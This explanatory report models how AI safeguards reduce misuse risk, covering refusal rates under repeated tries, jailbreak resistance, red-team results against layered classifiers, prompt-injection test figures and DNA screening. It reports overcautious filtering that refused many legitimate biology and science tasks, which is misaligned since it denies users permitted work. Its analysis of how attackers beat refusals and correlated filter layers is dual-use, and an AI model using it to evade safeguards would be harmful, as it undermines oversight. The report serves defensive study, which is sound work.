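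If the danger rises once and then levels off, a delay has a smaller benefit. Suppose AI models come to add 0.06 expected successes a year, and further progress adds nothing. A four-month delay prevents 0.02 expected successes, or about 3 per cent of the 0.6 that AI would otherwise have added over the next ten years. The delay could prevent more if governments used the time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the newest models had found.

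In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that large companies' efforts to stop their models from giving harmful advice will eventually fail, because people can run smaller and cheaper open models on their own computers. He is right about any fixed level of danger, since open models will reach it sooner or later. It is less clear that he is right about the newest abilities, because as long as proprietary models stay ahead, their safeguards keep attackers from using the last few months of progress.

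### What attackers were using in late 2026

Recent cyberattacks suggest that many attackers do not need the best model. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. The agency said they combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models.

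*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that even older open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can be powerful when used skillfully, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

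The lag between open and proprietary models hardly matters for attacks like this one, because models that were good enough months ago still are. Stricter refusals from the leading companies would not have stopped anyone who was already using DeepSeek.

Safeguards may not have pushed these attackers towards open models, which also appeal because of their low cost, as the NCSC mentioned. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that high costs and restricted access were both becoming less of an obstacle to criminals, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's account show that some attackers still want commercial models. Few people would pay a criminal for access to them if every open model were an equally good substitute.

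The attacks all exploited known types of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organization that repairs its software is protected whichever model an attacker uses, open or proprietary, like a house with Hoepman's alarm that covers the whole building.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still try to make the model itself less useful to attackers. As Tse and colleagues argued, leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection than training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests.

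The best evidence comes from biology, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words). Their unrelated abilities did not suffer. These models were very small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may be better able to infer what the filter removed.

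Moonshot tried something similar with a leading model. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so filtering reduced the improvement from 57.5 percentage points to 48, or by about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

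Knowledge of hacking is probably harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Someone who understands how software works already knows much of what they need to understand how it breaks, and no developer wants to sell a model that cannot program. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is more specialized, and most customers would not notice if it were missing.

Filtering one open model also leaves the others unchanged. If the best unfiltered open model scored 60 per cent on the same test, the filter would lower the score available to attackers from 90.5 to 81. If another developer published an unfiltered model that scored 88, attackers would switch to it, and the filter would lower their score by only 2.5 points. The other developer could publish such a model at any time, and Moonshot could not withdraw the copies people had already made of its earlier models.

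### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still has to act on it, and some of the later steps have their own safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence matches a known pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used. If it stopped half of the people who reached it, it would halve the risk from plots that depend on ordering DNA, even if every AI model were unprotected.

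But customers can choose their supplier, so an attacker can again take the least protected route within this step. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to screen orders, estimates that they have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. Suppose that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, that suppliers are equally good whether or not they screen, and that each attacker places one order. Suppose also that some attackers know which suppliers do not screen, while the rest choose at random in proportion to market share.

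| Share of the market that screens | Attackers stopped if none know which suppliers screen | Attackers stopped if half know | Attackers stopped if all know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 23% | 0% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% | 0% |
| 95% | 86% | 43% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Screening stops uninformed attackers in proportion to its coverage, but it stops no informed attackers until every supplier screens. When some attackers are informed and others are not, going from 80 to 95 per cent coverage stops another 7 per cent of all attackers, and going from 95 to 100 per cent stops another 47 per cent. A supplier with a tiny share of the market can therefore account for much of the remaining risk.

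The informed attackers are likely to be the more capable ones, so counting the people that partial coverage stops overstates its value. But the suppliers that do not screen may be slower, less reliable or unwilling to ship abroad. The table does not include these disadvantages, which make switching less attractive.

The table also assumes that screening works. In a test that Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that screening should have stopped. If most checks fail, persuading the remaining suppliers to adopt them will do little good, and improving the checks should come first.

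Governments have mostly relied on voluntary screening. The 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. It placed no requirement on private buyers, and a terrorist would be unlikely to use federal funding. It would have affected attackers mainly indirectly, because suppliers that refused to screen would have lost some legitimate customers. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed without a new one.

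In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening in the European Union, and in early 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it of American suppliers. Such laws would cover companies that have no commercial reason to join a voluntary scheme. A supplier that sold only outside the European Union and the United States would still be free not to screen.

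## Refusal rates when attackers can try again

An attacker who can't find a less protected model may still succeed by asking the same one again. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests answers one in 100, and someone who has spent months planning a mass killing might well ask several hundred times. A 99 per cent refusal rate may therefore reduce the risk by less than 99 per cent.

### When one answer is enough

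Let q be the share of harmful requests that a model answers, so that a refusal rate of 99 per cent means a q of 1 per cent. Suppose an actor makes m tries, each with the same independent chance of working. The at-least-one formula then applies, with tries in place of actors:

chance of an answer = 1 − (1 − q)^m

An actor who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one answer if each try has a 1 per cent chance of being answered, and a 26 per cent chance if each try has a 0.1 per cent chance. Raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore cuts the share of requests answered by 90 per cent but this actor's chance of an answer by only 73 per cent. For an actor who gives up after one try, both fall by 90 per cent.

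Higher refusal rates work best against people who give up easily. Suppose 990 casual actors each try three times and ten persistent ones each try 1,000 times. At a refusal rate of 99 per cent, about 29 casual actors and all ten persistent ones get an answer. At 99.9 per cent, about three casual actors and six persistent ones do. The total falls by about three quarters, but the share who are persistent rises from 25 to 68 per cent. If persistent people are also more capable, the risk falls proportionally less than the number of people who get an answer.

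### When a task needs several answers

Most plans for a catastrophe would need more than one piece of information. If a task needs k separate answers and the actor makes m tries for each, then:

chance of getting every answer = [1 − (1 − q)^m]^k

As in the risk chain model, the actor has to pass every step. If the actor needs five answers and can try 300 times for each, the chance of getting all five is 78 per cent at a refusal rate of 99 per cent and about 0.1 per cent at 99.9 per cent. A tenfold cut in the share of requests answered makes this actor over 600 times less likely to succeed.

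The number of tries matters just as much. With ten tries per answer instead of 300, a refusal rate of 99 per cent leaves an attacker a 1 in 125,000 chance of succeeding. A ban that stops people from asking repeatedly can therefore reduce the risk more than a higher refusal rate.

The next table is for an actor who tries 300 times to get each answer. The share of requests that are answered falls by half with each row.

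| Refusal rate | Expected answers per step (qm) | Chance of one answer | Chance of all five | Fall in the chance of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 12 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | – |
| 98% | 6 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1% |
| 99% | 3 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 21% |
| 99.5% | 1.5 | 77.8% | 28.5% | 63% |
| 99.75% | 0.75 | 52.8% | 4.1% | 86% |
| 99.875% | 0.375 | 31.3% | 0.3% | 93% |

Raising the refusal rate from 96 to 98 per cent does almost nothing to reduce the danger from this actor, while raising it from 99 to 99.5 per cent removes most of it. A developer who judged refusals by the first increase might give up on them just before they became effective.

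For small changes in q, the elasticity of the actor's chance of success is approximately:

elasticity = k × qm ÷ (e^(qm) − 1)

This is k times the elasticity for independent actors. It never exceeds 1 if one answer is enough, but it approaches 5 as qm falls towards zero if the task needs five answers. The gain is exactly proportional when qm is about 1.3 for a task that needs two answers, 2.7 for five and 3.6 for ten.

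Let q be the chance that a try gets an answer, and m the number of tries per step. As a rough rule, the effect of a higher refusal rate changes near qm = 1, where the actor can expect one answer per step. When qm is well above 1, raising the refusal rate reduces the actor's chance of success only slightly. When qm is below 1, it reduces that chance more than proportionally for any task that needs several answers. An actor who makes ten tries per step reaches qm = 1 at a refusal rate of 90 per cent, and one who makes 10,000 reaches it at 99.99 per cent.

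The formula fixes the number of tries for each answer, but a sensible actor would move on after getting one and spend the remaining tries on harder steps. If the actor can divide 1,500 tries freely among five answers, the chance of getting them all is 99.9 per cent when the refusal rate is 99 per cent, and 1.9 per cent when it is 99.9 per cent. The higher refusal rate then makes success about 54 times less likely instead of 600, which is still far more than the tenfold fall in q.

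### Tries that are not independent

A model that refuses a question once may refuse it every time. Suppose q, the chance of an answer on each try, averages 1 per cent because the model answers one question in ten with a probability of 10 per cent and never answers the others. An actor who tries a randomly chosen question 300 times will almost certainly get an answer if it is one the model sometimes answers, so the overall chance of an answer is about 10 per cent. It would be 95 per cent if q were 1 per cent for every question.

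At a refusal rate of 99 per cent, an actor who needs five answers has a 78 per cent chance of getting them all if the tries are independent. At the same refusal rate, the chance is 1 in 100,000 if the weak questions are scattered at random, and 10 per cent if they cluster by subject, so that all five are weak or none is.

Repeated attempts also matter in prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's new leading model in September, describes a test with 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 tries would succeed was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

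If every scenario in the test were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, 300 tries would raise those figures to 83 and 99.8 per cent, and the newer model would be only 17 per cent safer. If instead some scenarios were always vulnerable and the others never were, further tries would add nothing, and the newer model would remain 69 per cent safer.

Attackers can also learn from refusals, which makes later tries more likely to work. Suppose q, the chance that a single try gets an answer, starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles after every 100 tries. The chance of getting an answer within 300 tries is then 50 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if q stayed the same.

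Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which an attacker can learn from failed attempts. The two are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards and reserves Mythos for vetted users. An attacking program can call the model up to 400 times for help with a cyberattack. It finds out when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5.

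### Wrong answers and other sources

An answer helps an attacker only if it is correct. Suppose that one answer in five contains a serious error and the attacker cannot tell which. The chance that five answers are all correct is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. An attacker with a 78 per cent chance of getting five answers therefore has only a 25 per cent chance of getting five correct ones. If the attacker can spot errors and ask again, that chance rises to 62 per cent.

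Hackers can often check a model's answer within seconds by running the code. In biology, a failed experiment may take weeks and leave the cause unclear. A given refusal rate may therefore protect better against a biological attack than against a cyberattack of similar complexity. But errors the attacker can't spot lower the chance of success by the same percentage at every refusal rate, so they don't change the percentage by which a higher refusal rate reduces that chance.

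The formula also holds only if the model is the only source for each answer. If an actor has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the five answers elsewhere, perhaps in a textbook or from another model, raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the chance of success from 88 to 10 per cent, a ninefold fall instead of a 600-fold one. If the model refused every request, the actor would still have a 3 per cent chance of success.

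Trajectory Labs, an outside tester for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours sending Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in tasks that required an attack on a publicly documented software flaw. According to Anthropic, the testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical parts. Fable 5.1 had contributed only material that Anthropic's rules allow, so refusing every request that those rules prohibit would not have prevented these attacks. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well on their own.

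A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer nearly every request, so the number of answers an attacker needs hardly matters. If an actor had a 5 per cent chance of obtaining one, the chance of success at a refusal rate of 99.9 per cent would be about 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

### Refusal rates published in 2026

Anthropic tests its models with single requests in seven languages and 16 areas, including illegal drugs and violence. It reports the share of harmful requests that the model responded to without giving harmful help, and the share of sensitive but acceptable requests that it refused. It tests each model both without standing instructions and with those used on its website, claude.ai.

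| Model | Harmless response to harmful requests | The same, on claude.ai | Acceptable requests refused | The same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

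None of these figures measures q for a would-be mass killer. The requests are not disguised, and the tests leave out the separate programs that screen conversations in the finished product. Anthropic also grades strictly. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5 mostly because of requests about illegal drugs, which it often refused while adding practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic counted many of these responses as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

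On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's share of harmful responses is 0.47 per cent, about an eleventh of the 5.33 per cent without the website's instructions. If these figures did apply to an attacker who needs one answer and makes 300 tries, the instructions would reduce the chance of success by 24 per cent. For an attacker who needs five answers and makes ten tries for each, they would reduce it by more than 99.99 per cent. The same pair of refusal rates is therefore compatible with almost any reduction in risk, depending on how many answers the attacker needs and how many tries they make.

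An average over many subjects can also move in the opposite direction from the results that matter for catastrophes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. But Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons.

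Those longer conversations test whether a model keeps behaving appropriately as a simulated user gradually steers it towards harm. Without the website's instructions, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic scores each subject using different criteria, so scores for biological weapons and surveillance cannot be compared.

In OpenAI's best-known figure, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is much harder than one that uses undisguised requests, so the result doesn't make Astra less safe than a Claude model that scores 99 per cent on those. Sol's score doesn't show how it treats ordinary users, because OpenAI says it built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, which also makes Sol look worse compared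 with Astra. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

OpenAI also publishes a measure that allows for repeated tries. In its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n tries. If the tries were independent and each had a chance q of getting unsafe help, the chance of an actor getting none in n tries would be (1 − q)^n. This measure is more informative about persistent attackers than a refusal rate, but it leaves out the screening programs in the finished product and what an actor would do with an answer.

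A test that finds no failures can't rule out a low failure rate. The testing company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. If those prompts were independent, the result is still compatible with a chance of success per prompt, q, of up to about 0.045 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that upper limit, an actor with 300 tries would have about a 13 per cent chance of getting an answer. Showing with the same confidence that a refusal rate is at least 99.99 per cent would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

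### The cost to legitimate researchers

Developers could make models refuse far more requests, but many dangerous questions are also ordinary scientific ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Whether it is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why, but a model has only the user's text to go on. It therefore refuses some legitimate users and answers some malicious ones, who can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

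Legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. Anthropic's screening system, Constitutional Classifiers, wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent of queries, according to a figure Wybitul cites. If one biology question in 100,000 came from an attacker, a filter with that rate would block about 500 legitimate questions for every harmful one it stopped. A scientist who asked 200 questions would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors were random.

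The errors mostly affect people in a few fields. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described the approach as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

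Biologists saw a much higher rate than 5 per cent. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, and its safeguards flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Longer tasks give a filter more chances to make a mistake. A filter that wrongly stopped 0.5 per cent of steps at random would interrupt 35 per cent of 86-step tasks.

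Anthropic's own figures for how often Fable 5 refuses acceptable requests reflect hardly any of this. The rate is 0.01 per cent without the website's instructions and 0.59 per cent with them. These tests leave out the screening programs, so they measure the caution of the model alone, not of the product a researcher uses.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the safeguards so that Fable 5 blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, but it continued to bar work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If nearly all the newly allowed requests were harmless, the change would have helped many researchers and added little risk. Virologists gained much less, though some of them work on the vaccines and treatments that a pandemic would require.

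The retry formula helps show when a stricter filter is worth the legitimate requests it blocks. Suppose a developer can raise the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 96 to 98 per cent by blocking twice as many legitimate ones. Against an actor who needs five answers and makes 300 tries for each, the change lowers the chance of success by only 1 per cent, so researchers have more legitimate requests blocked for almost no added protection. If the actor can make only ten tries for each answer, the same change lowers the chance of success by 95 per cent.

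## Jailbreak resistance and the time it costs attackers

Each failed attempt also takes up an attacker's time. A safeguard that a determined person can defeat may still prevent most attacks if defeating it takes longer than most attackers will spend. Developers can measure how long a safeguard takes to defeat by paying skilled people to attack their models. How much a given delay reduces the risk depends on how patient the attackers are and whether each has to find a jailbreak alone.

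### From hours of evasion to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to convert such measurements into an estimate of risk. The model covers novices working alone. Experts on the threat first estimate the number of attempts novices make per year (a), the average damage from a success (D), and how long people will keep at an attempt before they give up. This "willingness to pay" is a probability distribution over time, f(t).

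The experts then draw a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after t weeks of effort. They draw one curve for a world without the AI assistant and another for a world where the assistant has no safeguards. The chance rises sooner in the second.

Next, the developer hires a red team to test the safeguards by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected assistant's). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines these curves into one function, E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

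This function shifts the time-cost curve. If a novice makes Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and makes 10 requests a week. With no safeguards, this takes 4 weeks. If evading the safeguards for 40 requests adds 8 weeks, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 12 weeks.

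The last step is to average the chance of success over the time people are willing to spend:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm without any assistant. The printed formula for harm without an assistant appears to be wrong, because it uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. That would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down. Clymer and colleagues define a curve for a world with no assistant but leave it out of their equations, and it almost certainly belongs in this formula.

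Like the earlier formula for expected harm, this one assumes that harm is proportional to the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of independent attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Their model therefore leaves out people who decide to attack because the assistant makes it look easy.

They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Under this assumption, very strong safeguards could reduce the risk below what it was before the assistant existed, because novices would waste months on jailbreaks. A sensible novice would instead give up and work without the assistant.

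### How long attackers persist

The effect of a delay depends on how many people would keep working through it. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose 50 people a year would spend at least 4 weeks on an attack. Anyone who finishes the work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, and anyone who stops early has none. The work takes 4 weeks with an unprotected assistant, 12 weeks with a safeguarded one and 16 weeks with no assistant.

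If the time attackers are willing to keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 weeks, the same fraction of those remaining gives up each week. Of those who would persist for 4 weeks, e^(−8/4), or 13.5 per cent, would persist for 12. A Pareto distribution has a longer tail, so more attackers are extremely persistent. With an exponent of 1, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the time needed, so 4/12, or 33 per cent, of the same group would persist for 12 weeks.

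| Expected deaths per year | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant (4 weeks) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Safeguarded assistant (12 weeks) | 677 | 1,667 |
| No assistant (16 weeks) | 249 | 1,250 |
| Deaths that the safeguarded assistant adds | 428 | 417 |

The safeguards cut total deaths by 86 per cent under the exponential distribution and by 67 per cent under the Pareto. But the safeguarded assistant adds almost the same number of deaths in both columns, because very persistent people are also more likely to finish without help. If nobody could do the work without the assistant, it would add all 677 or 1,667 deaths, and the length of the tail would matter much more.

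In that case, a further delay would also make the two columns diverge. If the safeguards extended the work to 24 weeks, 0.7 per cent of the original 50 people would persist under the exponential distribution and 17 per cent under the Pareto. Each doubling of the time needed halves the number of attackers who persist under this Pareto distribution, whereas under the exponential each doubling removes a larger share than the one before.

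Nobody has measured how long would-be mass killers persist, so developers rely on experts' guesses. There is some reason to expect a long tail. Suppose that nine in ten attackers would persist for an average of 2 weeks and the rest for an average of 22, with an exponential distribution within each group. The overall average is still 4 weeks, but 29 per cent of those who persist for at least 4 weeks also persist for at least 12. Nearly all of them come from the group with the 22-week average.

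The tail of very persistent attackers matters less if the chance of success builds up gradually. If every week of work adds the same small chance, tripling the time each stage takes cuts the expected harm by two thirds under either distribution, provided nobody persists so long that the chance levels off. A few very persistent people make up most of the risk when a project is long and can succeed only at the end.

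### When a universal jailbreak appears

Clymer and colleagues use their model to simulate a sudden failure of an assistant's safeguards. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears that makes the assistant behave as if it had none. People in the middle of an attempt keep their progress and work faster from then on. In the example run, the risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

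The risk takes time to rise because the attempts take months. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month of a warning, which in this simulation would leave two months to spare.

The three-month figure is only illustrative. It depends on example parameters in what Clymer and colleagues call a "toy model", and on the assumption that nobody starts a new attempt because of the jailbreak. If news of the jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, the risk would cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues also point out that a one-month response is far too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

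### One discovery, many users

A published jailbreak saves every later attacker the work of finding one. The people who find jailbreaks are often hobbyists or researchers with no wish to hurt anyone, so reducing the number of attackers may hardly affect how soon a jailbreak becomes public.

Suppose that 10,000 hobbyists each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of finding and publishing a universal jailbreak. The expected number of published jailbreaks is ten, and at least one is almost certain. If the developer makes jailbreaks ten times harder to find, the chance of at least one is still 63 per cent. Another tenfold increase in difficulty lowers it to 9.5 per cent. Because the chance starts near 100 per cent, the immediate fall in risk can understate the value of early improvements.

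Even a small chance of a published jailbreak can account for much of the risk. In the example with 50 attackers and an exponential distribution, a jailbreak that was public all year would raise expected deaths from 677 back to 5,000. If the chance of this were 9.5 per cent, the average would be about 1,090 deaths, and 44 per cent of them would come from years when the jailbreak was public.

Jailbreaks can also outlast the model they were made for. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a publicly available jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In their tests, low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area, including chemical and biological weapons. Groups can also pass on techniques. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking,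 according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

In 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes sharing into account. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and adds up scores for four factors: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for the last factor. One that took months of specialist work and that its finder has kept confidential gets zero. Since each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, adding scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities.

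The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before anyone knew of the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

### Layers that fail together

Developers combine safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If a model wrongly answers 10 per cent of jailbreak attempts, and a separate filter misses 10 per cent of harmful answers, 1 per cent of attempts get past both, provided the failures are independent.

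The layers may not be independent. If the developer trained both on similar examples, an unfamiliar kind of attack could defeat both. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks share a feature that beats every layer, and that each layer independently misses 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, so testing one layer alone would not reveal the shared weakness.

| Attacks that get through | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
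|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Some failures with a common cause | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

When the layers share a common cause of failure, the second layer cuts successful attacks by about half instead of nine tenths, and the third stops almost no additional attacks. Halving one layer's independent failures would lower the share of attacks that get past two layers only from 5.3 to 5.1 per cent. Halving the common-cause failures would lower it to 2.8 per cent.

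Layers that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of filter that Anthropic uses to catch requests for help with weapons. One is a separate language model that reads the conversation. The other, called a probe, is a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The errors of a probe and a language model were more independent than those of two language models. A probe paired with a language model also stopped more jailbreaks than two language models did, although all of the filters were trained on the same kind of data.

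OpenAI has also worked on different layers in turn, strengthening the filters around the model for GPT-5.6 and then the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra. Astra alone fails to refuse 8.5 per cent of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's cyberattack test set. If a filter missed 10 per cent of harmful answers, the combined failure rate could be 0.85 per cent if the two layers failed independently, or as high as 8.5 per cent if the filter missed every attack that Astra failed to refuse. Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish these cases, so developers need to test the whole system.

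### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Anthropic has published the most detailed results of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one filter for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a version of that system with three newer designs. Testers competed for payment to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. It counted as universal if it worked on all eight.

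| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A probe, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak for the system with separate filters, and 100 hours for the single filter. The last system in the table was the one Anthropic designed for everyday use.

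The last row alone is weak evidence of progress. At the rate for separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer systems together are stronger evidence, because they had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and the same rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is rough because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the payments as testing went on.

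Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If they were equally likely to find one in any given hour, the average rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work, which some attackers would accept.

The testers may also have been less capable than the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for the system that runs a low-compute filter followed by a stronger one, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row of the table therefore applies only to the programme's testers.

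The final system resisted jailbreaks better than the one Sharma and colleagues described, and it wrongly blocked less ordinary traffic (0.05 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent). Its filters also needed less than a twentieth of the computing power of the older design, which makes it cheaper for a developer to screen every conversation.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For the later one, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over 7 hours.

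This is roughly a fortyfold improvement, but 7 hours is short compared with the months an attack may take. Suppose an attack takes 4 weeks of full-time work plus the time to find a universal jailbreak, which the attacker then uses for every request. The next table gives the share of people willing to spend 4 weeks who would also spend the extra time, under the same two distributions as before.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Exponential | Pareto |
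|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 7 hours | 96% | 96% |
| 280 hours | 17% | 36% |

Increasing the time a jailbreak takes from 10 minutes to 7 hours would stop only about 4 per cent of these attackers. Another fortyfold increase, to 280 hours, would stop most of the rest. Early improvements in resistance can therefore look impressive in tests but do little to reduce the risk, while later improvements of the same proportion reduce it much more.

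The table is too pessimistic if attackers are less skilled than the UK AI Security Institute's staff. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar jailbreak. A novice who needed 40 times as long as an expert would already be in the bottom row. But this protection disappears if an expert publishes the jailbreak.

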